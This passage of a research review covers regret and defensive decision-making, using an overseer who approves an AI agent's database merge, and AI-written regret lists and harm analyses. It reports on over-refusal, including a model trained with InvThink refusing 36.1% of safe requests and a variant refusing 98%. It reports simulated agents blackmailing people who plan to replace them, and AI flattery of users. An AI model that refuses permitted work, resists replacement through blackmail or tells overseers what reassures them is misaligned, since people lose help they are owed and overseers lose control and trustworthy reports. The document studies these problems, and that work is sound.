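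A list that names only the regrets of approving is a bad idea on either side's account. If Baron and Ritov are right, it reinforces a bias that many overseers already have. Connolly and Reb hold that people choose by comparing the regrets they expect, and such a list would distort that comparison.

### What counts as doing nothing

The company could try to use omission bias to encourage approvals by having the merge run at midnight unless the overseer stops it. In a 1992 study that Baron and Ritov describe, people favoured keeping the status quo when that required no action, but favoured giving it up when keeping it required action.

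It isn't clear that this would spare the overseer any regret. *Decision avoidance and post-decision regret* (Han, Quadflieg and Ludwig, 2023) pooled 59 results from 13 papers on ways of avoiding a decision, such as postponing it or passing it to someone else. Keeping things as they were was the only way that reliably reduced regret, by 0.45 standard deviations. The effect of not acting was unclear, and a merge that runs by itself still changes the databases. The merge would also run if the overseer were asleep, so running it by default is a poor way to reduce overcaution when nobody can undo the result.

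### Fear of blame

An overseer may also cancel a sound merge because they fear being punished if it fails. This fear differs from regret, which people can feel even if nobody else learns about the decision, but the two can lead to the same choices. If the overseer correctly values the company's loss at 400 but adds 800 for the risk to their own job, the total is 1,200 and the threshold is again 7.7%.

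In *C. Y. A.* (short for "cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) asked 950 managers in a German public administration about defensive decisions, in which a manager passes over the option they think best for the organisation in order to protect themselves. On average, the managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been at least partly defensive. About 80% reported at least one such decision, and 17% reported five or more.

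The true figures may well be higher, since people have reasons to under-report this, and managers who expected embarrassing answers could decline to pass the survey on to their staff. Artinger and colleagues identify a team's reaction to failure as a major cause, particularly whether people look for someone to blame or try to learn what went wrong, though a survey alone can't establish causation.

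*Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 315 managers responded to invented scenarios. Defensive decisions increased when the scenario combined a leader who did not seem authentic with low psychological safety, meaning that people could not admit mistakes without fear of embarrassment or punishment. Either an authentic leader or a safe team was enough to prevent the increase. The paper also gives a first estimate that defensive decisions cost the organisation 10.8% of its annual revenue in missed opportunities.

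Doctors may fear harming a patient more than being sued, though their fear of lawsuits gets most of the attention. Ostrovsky, Novack and colleagues surveyed 1,122 emergency clinicians in Massachusetts for *Perspectives of Emergency Clinicians About Medical Errors Resulting in Patient Harm* (2022). On a six-point scale, fear of making a mistake that harmed a patient averaged 4.40, and fear of one that led to a lawsuit averaged 3.40. Clinicians who had more of one fear tended to have more of the other. The survey didn't measure whether either fear led to more tests.

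Clinicians can find it hard to say which motive is behind a decision. In *Defensive healthcare practice*, a review of interviews and similar studies, several clinicians suggested that defensive and medically sound reasons can operate together. Some also felt guilt and regret after making decisions that they thought lacked a good clinical basis. Trying to avoid blame can therefore create regret. An overseer who cancels a merge they believe is sound could feel the same way, even if nobody finds out that it was sound.

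A list of regrets can't do much about blame. If the company dismisses people for faulty merges and never asks about cancelled ones, it is sensible for the overseer to cancel, however balanced the list is. To change that, the company would have to review cancelled merges as well, and judge each decision by what the overseer could have known at the time.

### Blame for disagreeing with an AI

People may judge someone more harshly for overruling an AI's opinion. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. They read about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality, and decided whether the radiologists were liable.

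For the brain bleed, just over 56% sided against the radiologist when the case did not mention an AI. When an AI had also missed the bleed, the figure was 50%. When the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed, it was nearly 75%.

This pushes doctors towards agreeing with the AI. A doctor who doubts an AI's warning has a strong reason to order another scan anyway, because being wrong is much worse for the doctor after overruling the AI than after agreeing with it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, points out in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of the extra tests, and that everyone pays for them.

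The experiment shows only part of the pressure on doctors. In both cases the radiologist had missed something real, so jurors never judged a doctor who had followed a false alarm and harmed a patient with an unnecessary procedure. Jurors might punish such a doctor too, which would give doctors some reason to resist a bad warning.

Other research suggests that the pressure to agree with an AI depends on what it recommends. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) gave people a case in which a cancer patient came to harm after a doctor either accepted or rejected an AI's advice about a chemotherapy dose. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale.

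When the AI recommended the standard dose, 1,202 US adults rated the doctor 5.45 on average for accepting the advice and 4.74 for rejecting it. The difference was similar among 248 German doctors (6.03 and 5.31), whose colleagues advise courts on such cases. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, the ratings for accepting and rejecting the advice did not differ meaningfully in either group. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had already found the same pattern as the US result in a study of 2,000 adults.

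Fear of blame could therefore push an overseer to approve a routine merge if an AI has recommended it, and to cancel if the AI has warned against it. A list that covers only the possible regrets of approving is in effect a warning. If the company keeps the list on file, an overseer who approves a merge that fails will have to explain why they ignored it, while one who cancels has followed the AI's apparent advice.

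The juror experiments suggest two ways to reduce this pressure. One is to record how often the AI is wrong. In the case where both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong reduced the share siding against the radiologist from half to a third. The other is to have the person form an opinion before seeing the AI's. Penn State reports a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, in which nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's warning. When the radiologist read it both before and after the warning, 53% did. An overseer could similarly write down a provisional decision before opening the list.

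### When regret makes people act

Regret can also make people act when they should hold back. *At Least I Tried* (Itzkin, Van Dijk and Azar, 2016) describes research on football goalkeepers, who almost always jump to one side during penalty kicks, although this lowers their chance of stopping the ball. Because jumping is the norm, a goalkeeper regrets letting in a goal more after standing still than after jumping.

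An earlier bad result can also make holding back the more regrettable choice, as with the football coach whose team had been losing. Han and colleagues found this pattern in their pooled results. Itzkin and colleagues asked 330 Israelis to judge people in six stories whose decisions had failed, and found that participants attributed less regret to acting when there was a reason for change. If keeping the databases separate caused a billing disaster last month, the overseer may approve a poor merge partly to be able to say they did something.

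The overseer's personality could matter too. In the same study, people who focused more on achieving gains than on avoiding losses attributed less regret to failed actions, but their focus made no difference to the regret they attributed to failed inaction.

Defensive medicine shows both tendencies. Doctors can order tests of little value or avoid risky patients and procedures, and *Triggers of defensive medical behaviours* (Renkema, Ahaus and colleagues, 2019) treats these as separate behaviours. *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice* cites a 2012 survey in Chicago in which 92% of medical students and 96% of trainee doctors reported providing extra services of little value, while 34% and 43% reported avoiding risky treatments or patients. A defensive overseer might therefore ask for one more test rather than cancel. Asking for the test is the better mistake if it costs 30, but a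 company that runs unnecessary tests on every merge will still lose a lot.

Fear of missing out is another reason to act. Artinger and colleagues mention managers who, before the 2008 financial crisis, bought investments they thought were overpriced, because everyone else was buying them. An overseer could feel the same pressure if every other department has merged its databases and is boasting about the results.

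Regret can also make an overseer too willing to approve. If regret for a missed benefit gets three times the weight of regret for a bad approval, the threshold rises from 20% to 300/(300 + 400), or about 43%. At a 30% chance of a fault, the overseer then approves, and the company loses 50 on average. A list that named only the regrets of approving might help this overseer, but a designer can't know in advance which kind of overseer will read it.

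### Stating both regrets before deciding

The obvious remedy is to consider the possible regret from acting as well as from not acting. Benjamin Djulbegovic, Iztok Hozo and Athanasios Tsalatsanis, who study medical decisions, have developed a way for doctors to quantify both. It builds on the treatment threshold, the chance of disease above which a doctor should treat. Courbage and Peter (2021), who apply the threshold to vaccination, trace it to work by Pauker and Kassirer in 1975.

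The method has four steps.

1. The doctor rates, from 0 to 100, how much they would regret withholding a treatment that the patient turned out to need.
2. On the same scale, the doctor rates how much they would regret giving a treatment that the patient turned out not to need.
3. Dividing the second rating by the sum of both gives the threshold.
4. The doctor compares the threshold with the patient's chance of having the disease, which might come from a test or a statistical model, and treats if the chance is higher.

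Suppose a doctor rates the regret of wrongly withholding a drug at 80 and the regret of wrongly giving it at 20. The threshold for treating is 20/(20 + 80), or 20%, so the doctor would treat a patient with a 30% chance of the disease. A colleague who rated both mistakes at 40 would have a threshold of 50% and would not treat the same patient.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the ratings, so people who overestimate all their future regrets by the same proportion will get the same threshold as people who predict them correctly. But if someone exaggerates only the regret of acting, the threshold will include that exaggeration, so the method doesn't correct for omission bias.

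That measurement could be the most useful part for an overseer. Suppose they rate approving a faulty merge at 60 and cancelling a sound one at 5. By these ratings, they should cancel whenever the chance of a fault is above 5/65, or 7.7%. Software could point out that they rate the first mistake as 12 times as bad as the second, whereas the company's payoffs make it 4 times as bad. The overseer might reply that the payoffs leave out the harm to customers, in which case the company should correct them. Otherwise, the overseer has a reason to reconsider.

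Patients can give the ratings themselves and decide by them. The overseer acts for the company, so the overseer's ratings should be used only as a check.

### Does a two-sided list remove the bias?

The experiments described so far give only indirect evidence about this. None of them gave some people a one-sided list and others a two-sided one, then checked which group made better decisions.

Some indirect evidence is encouraging. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, people compared pairs of programmes for treating an invented cancer. One programme in each pair saved more lives, while the other relieved a painful or unpleasant symptom. People who chose between or rated the programmes favoured the one that saved more lives 60% of the time. Others filled in a missing survival rate to make the two programmes equally ethical to fund, and their answers favoured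 the programme that saved more lives 85% of the time. Stating the trade-off as a number seems to have made people give more weight to the number of lives saved.

But participants in the 1990 vaccine experiment also gave a number, the highest death rate they would accept, and many of their answers showed omission bias. Asking the overseer "How likely would a fault have to be before you cancelled?" therefore doesn't guarantee a good answer.

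Another result from the vaccine research may be more useful. Omission bias fell sharply when people learned that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would otherwise have killed. Baron and Ritov suggest that this encouraged people to think about deaths as a single total instead of weighing two kinds of death against each other. A two-sided list might do something similar if it put every regret in the same units. For a merge with a 10% chance of a fault and no test available, it could read:

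- If you approve, there is a 10% chance of losing 400. That is an average loss of 40.
- If you cancel, there is a 90% chance of giving up a gain of 100. That is an average loss of 90.

The difference between them is the 50 that the overcautious overseer gave up. A list that paired "Customers could lose their accounts for good" with "We would miss some efficiency gains" would also be two-sided, but the vague second entry would probably have little influence. A designer also shouldn't force the two sides to be the same length. If cancelling would lose almost nothing, padding that side of the list could encourage the overseer to approve a bad merge.

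Information alone may not change what people expect to regret. In *Messaging to Reduce Booster Hesitancy among the Fully Vaccinated*, people who wanted a COVID booster immediately were much more likely than others to expect greater regret from skipping it and falling ill. The researchers gave participants different explanations, but these did not affect which outcome participants expected to regret more.

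A good experiment would use practice merges that have a known chance of a fault and can't be tested first. When that chance is between about 8% and 20%, an overseer who gives bad approvals triple weight would cancel, while one who weighs both sides equally would approve. Above 20%, both should cancel. If a two-sided list removes the bias, it should increase approvals in the lower range and leave them unchanged above 20%. If approvals rise in both ranges, the list is only making people bolder, and a company that used it would approve merges it should cancel.

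## AI that lists possible regrets for a human decision-maker

An overseer with forty approvals a week won't write forty careful lists of regrets, so a company might ask an AI to write them. Premise 5 is that an AI can do this well enough and that people will use the lists well. No published experiment seems to have given people AI-written regrets or an AI-written premortem and measured whether they decided better. *Making LLMs Reliable When It Matters Most* (Jadad, 2025) concludes that people and AI working together can prevent "avoidable regret", but Jadad was the only human participant and did not measure decision quality. The useful evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of AI criticism and advice.

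### When the list appears and who writes it

Suppose an AI adviser, separate from the agent that will run the merge, reads the agent's plan. It could show the overseer a list of regrets at one of three points:

- Before any choice. The list can direct the overseer to the weak parts of the plan, but the overseer may never form an opinion of their own.
- After a first choice. The overseer provisionally approves, tests or cancels, then reads the list and can change their mind. This takes longer, and some people will defend whatever they chose first.
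- Only when the two disagree. The overseer and the AI choose separately, and the list appears if their choices differ. This saves time, but it can't help when both make the same mistake. If neither notices that the agent will treat two customers named Maria Silva as one, the overseer approves the merge without seeing a list.

An AI could also guess what the person is likely to get wrong. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared explanations based on such a guess with explanations given after the person had answered. An AI could likewise base its list of regrets on a guess or give the list after the person has answered.

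The overseer could instead write the first list and have the AI add to it. Some evidence supports making people do this work themselves. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes an older experiment by Herzog and Hertwig in which people answered factual questions, considered how they might be wrong and answered again. Combining the two answers helped about ten times as much as simply asking for a second answer, though the benefit may still have been small. The drawback is that writing the list takes effort, and by the fortieth approval the overseer may just type "data loss" and wait for the AI's additions.

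### Measuring reliance

Researchers who study AI advice usually count how often people accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and reject correct advice (under-reliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured such mistakes. Aids such as explanations improved reliance in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Novices took part in 20 of the studies, so the results may not apply to experienced overseers.

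A list of regrets could make either mistake more likely. If the AI wrongly recommends approving the merge and lists only what the overseer would regret about cancelling it, the overseer is more likely to approve. If it wrongly warns against a sound merge, a list of what could go wrong makes the warning more convincing. Listing the regrets of rejecting advice helps when the advice is good, but the overseer doesn't know in advance whether it is. Even a balanced list could increase over-reliance by making the AI look thorough.

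Counting mistakes also treats missing a gain of 100 as equal to losing 400. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring payoffs instead. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. A person can lose money by following the AI too often or too rarely (reliance loss), or by following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

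For example, suppose an overseer wants to approve 100 merges that the AI advises cancelling, and nobody can test them. In 60 of them the databases share a customer number, and 3 of these merges are faulty. In the other 40 the databases don't share one, and 17 are faulty. Approving the 60 would earn 4,500 in total, while approving the 40 would lose 4,500, so the overseer should follow the AI only on those 40.

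An overseer who cancels those 40 and another 30 earns 2,250, half of what was possible, because they followed the AI too often. An overseer who cancels 40 of the 100 at random follows the AI as often as they should, but earns nothing on average. A frightening list could lead overseers to cancel too many, and a list of irrelevant regrets could lead them to cancel the wrong ones.

Researchers have not settled on one measure since then. Raees and Papangelis found that studies still define appropriate reliance in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare.

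### Second opinions

A list of regrets shown beside an AI's recommendation is a kind of second opinion. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI's recommendation. In two experiments, with 428 and 516 people, some participants always saw a second opinion too. These participants accepted wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often, and were not significantly more accurate overall. It made little difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI.

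In a third experiment, with 336 people, some could request a second opinion. Those who did were sometimes less likely to accept wrong advice and no more likely to reject right advice, but only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. This weakly supports letting the overseer request a list, because people who ask for help may differ from people who don't.

Whether it is worth rejecting more good and bad advice alike depends on how good the AI is. Suppose an AI recommends approving 1,000 merges that nobody can test, and the list leads overseers to cancel 20% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones. Cancelling a faulty merge saves 400, and cancelling a sound one gives up 100. If 100 merges are faulty, overseers cancel 20 faulty merges and 45 sound ones, which saves 8,000 and gives up 4,500. If a better AI recommends only 20 faulty merges, the same list saves 1,600 and gives up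 4,900, so it does more harm than good. As AI advice improves, a list has to get better at separating bad advice from good to be worth reading.

The evidence for showing both sides is better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. When two AIs argued opposite sides, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. When a single AI argued against a person's starting belief, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Most of these people were right at the start, so the single AI was presumably often arguing for the wrong answer. This is probably the closest existing evidence on how one-sided and two-sided lists compare, although an overseer has to weigh gains and losses as well as judge what is true.

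### AI critics in groups

An AI can also play devil's advocate, so that no one has to risk annoying colleagues by doing it. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an AI devil's advocate helped groups predict risks, but only under some conditions.

The largest recent result comes from Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person had information the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by sharing it. In some groups, an AI that didn't know which candidate was best summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members to speak and presented an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too early.

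The share of groups that chose correctly rose from 32.6% without the AI to 56.5% with it, whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. The AI achieved this without supplying the answer. But most participants received summaries as well as objections, so the experiment can't show how much the devil's advocate contributed. Part of the improvement may also have come from helping people agree, because a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously.

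When an overseer works with others, the AI might be most useful for bringing out what each person knows. The database engineer may know that the backup is old, and someone in sales may know that a big customer has two accounts on purpose.

Other experiments with AI critics provide less evidence about decision quality. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) focused on how people experienced discussions in 24 groups, each with three "senior" members and one "junior" member. When the AI raised its own counterarguments, the atmosphere and people's satisfaction improved. When juniors could also send it objections to rephrase and post as its own, they participated more but felt less safe. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior member felt less alone with an AI devil's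 advocate, but another doubted that it was worth the effort if the outcome would be the same.

### Prompts for checking an AI's plan

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like a failure list. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can continue. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such steps reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations did, though people found the most effective ones frustrating. Lu and colleagues note that these steps can also increase under-reliance.

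Ghosh and colleagues applied the idea to longer AI plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft, and planted errors in three of the plans. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step by choosing from AI-written options or writing their own. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed, much like a small premortem. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

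The group that looked for assumptions accepted flawed work less often than the group that imagined a step failing, but neither differed significantly from people who did no exercise. An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks found that looking for assumptions made people less accurate than doing no exercise. These inconsistent results make it hard to recommend either exercise. Participants rated imagining a failure as more helpful, even though that group accepted flawed work more often, so a company shouldn't choose a prompt just because its overseers like it.

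### How a sensible-looking list can mislead

An AI can list a regret that is plausible but irrelevant. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 162 people who reported medical training or experience answered medical exam questions, read an AI's analysis and could then revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, though some of the gain may have come from thinking again, because the study had no comparison group that reconsidered without the AI. On average across the models, people changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of cases.

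In one case, a patient with earwax could hear well and had no other problems. The participant first chose the correct answer, then changed it because the AI had said that the wax "may be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss". A list of regrets would contain many statements like this. For example, "A power cut could interrupt the merge" is true of every merge, so it doesn't help the overseer decide about a particular one.

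Stronger models generally did better. GPT-5.1 led people to correct a wrong answer in 25.6% of cases and to abandon a right one in 2.4%. Irrelevant warnings are therefore a reason to select items carefully rather than to avoid AI advice altogether.

Omissions are harder to notice, because an overseer who reads a list of sensible items may assume it is complete. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), teams listed the possible impacts of AI products. For a companion chatbot, teams that used an AI tool listed 48% more impacts than teams that didn't, and their lists scored higher on six of eight measures of quality. But the AI's own suggestions mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do, while people thought more about effects on society and over time. An AI's list for the merge might likewise cover every technical fault but leave out the sales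 team, who will spend months explaining changed account numbers to customers.

The AI may also favour whatever the user already wants to do. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money and how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it.

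People who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together with the AI than without it, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected the AI's flattery to push people further towards their first choice. Accuracy also improved slightly on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people allow for the flattery and still learn from what the AI tells them. When they instructed the AI to agree even more, people moved less towards each other, but they still ended up no further apart than people without an AI.

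This makes flattery less worrying than it first appears, but an overseer may use a regret list differently from a conversation. One good counterargument can change someone's mind in a conversation, whereas an overseer reading a list may simply count the items on each side. It therefore seems safer for the AI to write the list without knowing which way the overseer is leaning. People may not mind disagreement, either. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan et al., 2026) asked 121 people which of three AI advisers they would consult about everyday dilemmas. In 40% of choices, participants picked the adviser that reasoned from their values but recommended the opposite decision. An overseer who cares most about customers might therefore accept an objection more readily if it concerns customers.

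Finally, a list can be too long to weigh. An overseer who spends 30 seconds on each item in a 12-item list would need four hours a week to review 40 such lists. If the overseer only skims them, an important item is easy to miss. A limit of perhaps three items would help, but it makes the AI's choice of items more important.

### Regret after following AI advice

People sometimes regret acting on what an AI told them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. About 270 of them (0.018%) showed signs that the user had acted against their own values after delegating a decision or action to Claude. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted and regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't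 me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a decision don't always return to tell the AI. An AI company that looked only for regret would also overlook the people who were harmed but felt no regret. In 0.048% of conversations, people adopted false beliefs or acted on them with Claude's encouragement, and most of them still held those beliefs.

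Immediate satisfaction is no better a guide. Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such harm more favorably than usual. If a company trained an AI to write the lists that overseers rated highest, the AI might learn to write lists that reassure them.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later said that they had followed its advice. The advice rarely broke safety guidelines, but it did not improve their well-being. This shows that people can follow reasonable advice without benefiting, though not that they regretted it. Researchers testing regret lists therefore shouldn't count a changed decision as a success.

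*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons. A list of possible regrets that gives reasons the overseer can check should therefore be safer than a warning without reasons, provided the overseer checks them.

The source of advice may also affect regret. In *Guidance Source Matters* (2025), people prepared and analysed data with guidance from different sources. Their median rating of regret for relying on the guidance was 5.0 when it came from an AI and 2.0 when it came from an expert or a group of analysts. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) suggests a possible reason. People may regret a bad outcome more when they relied on an AI they can't understand, because they can't justify the decision. A list of possible regrets could reduce regret just by supplying a justification, so a trial can't judge the list by regret alone.

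### An experiment that would test the list

A decisive experiment would use people who approve database changes as part of their job. Each would decide on 40 practice merges whose chance of a fault the researchers know, with payoffs like those in the running example. Testing would be possible for only half of them, since an easy test can hide excessive caution. Everyone would see the agent's plan and an AI's recommendation, which would sometimes be wrong. The researchers would randomly assign people to six groups:

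1. No list.
2. No list, but an instruction to reread the plan for about as long as a list takes to read.
3. An AI-written one-sided list before they choose.
4. An AI-written two-sided list before they choose.
5. The same two-sided list after a first choice.
6. A list they write themselves, followed by the AI's two-sided list.

With 100 people in each group, the experiment would be only slightly larger than Lu and colleagues' second experiment. It wouldn't need a separate group for lists that appear only when a person disagrees with the AI, because the researchers could estimate that result from group 5. They would use people's final choices where they first disagreed with the AI and their first choices where they agreed.

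Some lists should be deliberately flawed, as in *Think Before You Accept* (2026), which gave students four sound and four flawed AI suggestions about their writing. Here, the researchers could remove the most important regret from a quarter of the lists and add several irrelevant regrets to another quarter. Comparing these with the normal lists would show how much omissions and padding matter. In group 5, the researchers could also tell the AI the person's first choice in half the cases, to see whether its list then favours that choice.

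The main outcome should be the average payoff per merge, minus the cost of the overseer's time. The researchers should calculate it from the known chance of a fault, so that luck doesn't affect the result. Counting only the faults prevented would favor an overseer who blocks every merge, including those that should go ahead. For example, among 100 merges that nobody can test, 80 might have a 5% chance of a fault and should go ahead, while the other 20 have a 40% chance and should not.

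| | Safer merges cancelled | Riskier merges cancelled | Expected faults prevented | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 0 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Selective list | 4 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 6.2 | 5,200 |
| Frightening list | 40 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 8 | 2,500 |

The frightening list prevents the most faults, but it leaves the company worse off than having no list.

The researchers should also record how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice, and separate reliance loss from discrimination loss. This requires knowing what people choose without an AI, so everyone should first judge a few similar merges alone. After the experiment, participants could learn how every option would have turned out and complete the Decision Regret Scale, a five-question measure that *Would I regret being different?* (2025) used in a study of attitudes to AI use. They should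 repeat it months later because regret changes with time.

The most important comparison is between the two-sided lists and rereading the plan. If the lists do better, the researchers should check whether they still do so on the last ten merges, when people are tired of reading lists. They should also check whether people do worse with a list that omits the main danger than with no list. If so, the company should use the AI only where it finds the main danger often enough to make up for the times it doesn't.

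## AI models that list possible harms before they answer or act

An AI can also list possible harms for its own use. Before merging the databases, the agent could write down what might go wrong, improve its plan and then ask the overseer for approval. The list might then help even if the overseer never read it. Of the two parts of Premise 5, it would matter less whether people use such lists well and more whether the AI can write a good one, because no person would be checking it.

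### Harms first, answer second

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *InvThink*, adapted the premortem for language models. Before answering a request, the model works through three steps:

1. It lists specific ways in which an answer could be unsafe, wrong or unethical.
2. For each harm, it explains what the consequences would be.
3. It sets constraints that would prevent the harms, then writes an answer that keeps to them.

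A language model normally draws its answer *y* from a probability distribution that depends on the request *x*, written *p*(*y* | *x*). With InvThink, it first draws a harm analysis *z* from *p*(*z* | *x*), and then an answer from *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*). The analysis changes how likely each answer is, but the answer can still violate the constraints. The rules that Doshi and colleagues wrote for their calendar agent are stricter because separate software enforces them.

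The simplest way to make a model follow the steps is to put them in its prompt. Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples. Kim and colleagues had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write harm analyses for these examples, averaging 2.4 harms each. They then added reinforcement learning, in which the model writes four responses to each request, a moderation tool scores the final answers for risk, and training makes the safer responses more likely. The tool doesn't score the harm analysis, so a model can get a high reward despite a poor analysis if its answer is harmless.

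The main test, TRIDENT, contains 2,652 harmful requests about finance, law and medicine. AI judges rated how harmful each answer was, from 1 to 5. The table gives averages for three fairly small models.

| Method | Judged harmfulness |
|---|---|
| No special prompt | 3.22 |
| Plain safety prompt | 2.62 |
| InvThink prompt | 2.19 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.89 |
| InvThink fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.57 |

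The InvThink prompt did better than a plain instruction to be safe, but the plain instruction alone produced more than half of the improvement. Ordinary safety training also lowered the score to 1.89 without any harm analysis, and InvThink lowered it by only about 0.3 more. Some stronger models may not need to list harms first. With o3 and GPT-5, InvThink scored almost the same as a plain safety prompt, although with Gemini 2.5 Pro it raised the safety score from 68% to 75%.

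Listing harms may also do little without the other two steps. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a strong chemical reaction using items from the kitchen. When the model only listed the risks, it described a reaction that produces toxic gas and warned the user never to try it. When it also explained the consequences, it suggested baking soda and vinegar. This is only one example, but it seems plausible that naming a harm often changes nothing. In the merge, noting that customers could lose their accounts helps only if the agent then decides to delete nothing until someone has restored the backup.

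Longer lists were not always better. Kim and colleagues asked models of different sizes to write 1 to 11 lines of reasoning about harm. Mid-sized models improved up to about seven lines and then levelled off, while one larger model did best with two to five and got slightly worse with more.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the teacher and one of the three AI judges, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. This probably doesn't explain the results, since InvThink also came first with the other two judges, and the prompt-only version had no teacher.

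A bigger problem is that the tests use fixed requests or scenarios. Kim and colleagues did include simulated companies in which an AI agent has a motive to harm people, for example because someone plans to replace it. The InvThink prompt reduced blackmail in these simulations by 90% on average. But they reward restraint, as does TRIDENT, on which a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

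### Refusing safe requests

Over-refusal occurs when an AI model refuses a safe request. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues measure it with XSTest, which includes safe requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with InvThink, an 8-billion-parameter model refused 92.7% of the unsafe requests, but also 36.1% of the safe ones.

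The over-refusal is unsurprising because the reward, which runs from 0 to 1, depends only on how risky the answer is, so a refusal earns about as much as a harmless and useful answer. Kim and colleagues therefore tried subtracting 0.3 whenever the model refused a request that an AI judge considered safe. Over-refusal fell only to 32.0%, while correct refusals stayed at 92.0%. The penalty is also crude because it is the same whether the user misses out on a joke or on medical advice.

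In another experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same 23,063 requests to test whether it matters that the list is about harms. One copy learned to list harms before answering, and the other learned to list positive goals. Both were very safe on harmful requests, but each also refused 98% of the safe requests in XSTest. The training answers were refusals, so both copies learned to refuse regardless of what they had listed. An agent trained this way might recommend cancelling every merge, and its list of harms would make the recommendation look well considered.

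Developers can try to prevent this by treating a needless refusal as a harm. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, describes the values and behaviour the company wants them to have. It treats the risk of Claude being too cautious as just as real as the risk of Claude doing harm. Anthropic holds that failing to help usually has a downside, though sometimes an acceptable one. So Claude is supposed to consider both what could go wrong if it helps and what people would lose if it doesn't, much as an overseer would with a two-sided list.

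The constitution describes how Anthropic intends Claude to behave, and the company acknowledges that Claude might not always behave that way. Considering both risks also doesn't determine how large each one is in a particular case. A developer could add a step to the InvThink prompt in which the model identifies what the user would lose from a refusal. Kim and colleagues compared lists of harms with lists of goals but didn't test a list of both.

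### Simulating a plan step by step

An agent can do damage when it carries out a plan, even if nobody asked for anything harmful. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested this in a simulated kitchen with 77 possible actions and 262 objects. AI models planned 100 cooking tasks, averaging about 27 actions each, and a program carried out the plans and recorded two kinds of failure.

An immediate failure stops an action from working, as when the agent tries to pick up an egg while already holding a bowl. A latent failure lets the plan continue but spoils the result, as when the agent cuts raw chicken on a board and then uses the same board for salad. Many latent failures are irreversible, and the merge of customer accounts could easily have one. If the agent matches customers by name alone, every command will run without an error, but live accounts will be lost.

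Without any special method, the best model produced an error-free plan for only 17 of the 100 tasks. Lu and colleagues compared two ways to improve the plans. In self-critique, the model writes a whole plan, checks it against a list of common mistakes and corrects it. In what they call counterfactual foresight, the model checks each step before adding it to the plan. It considers where everything is, whether the action is possible, what the action will change and whether it creates a hazard. If a check fails, the model changes the step.

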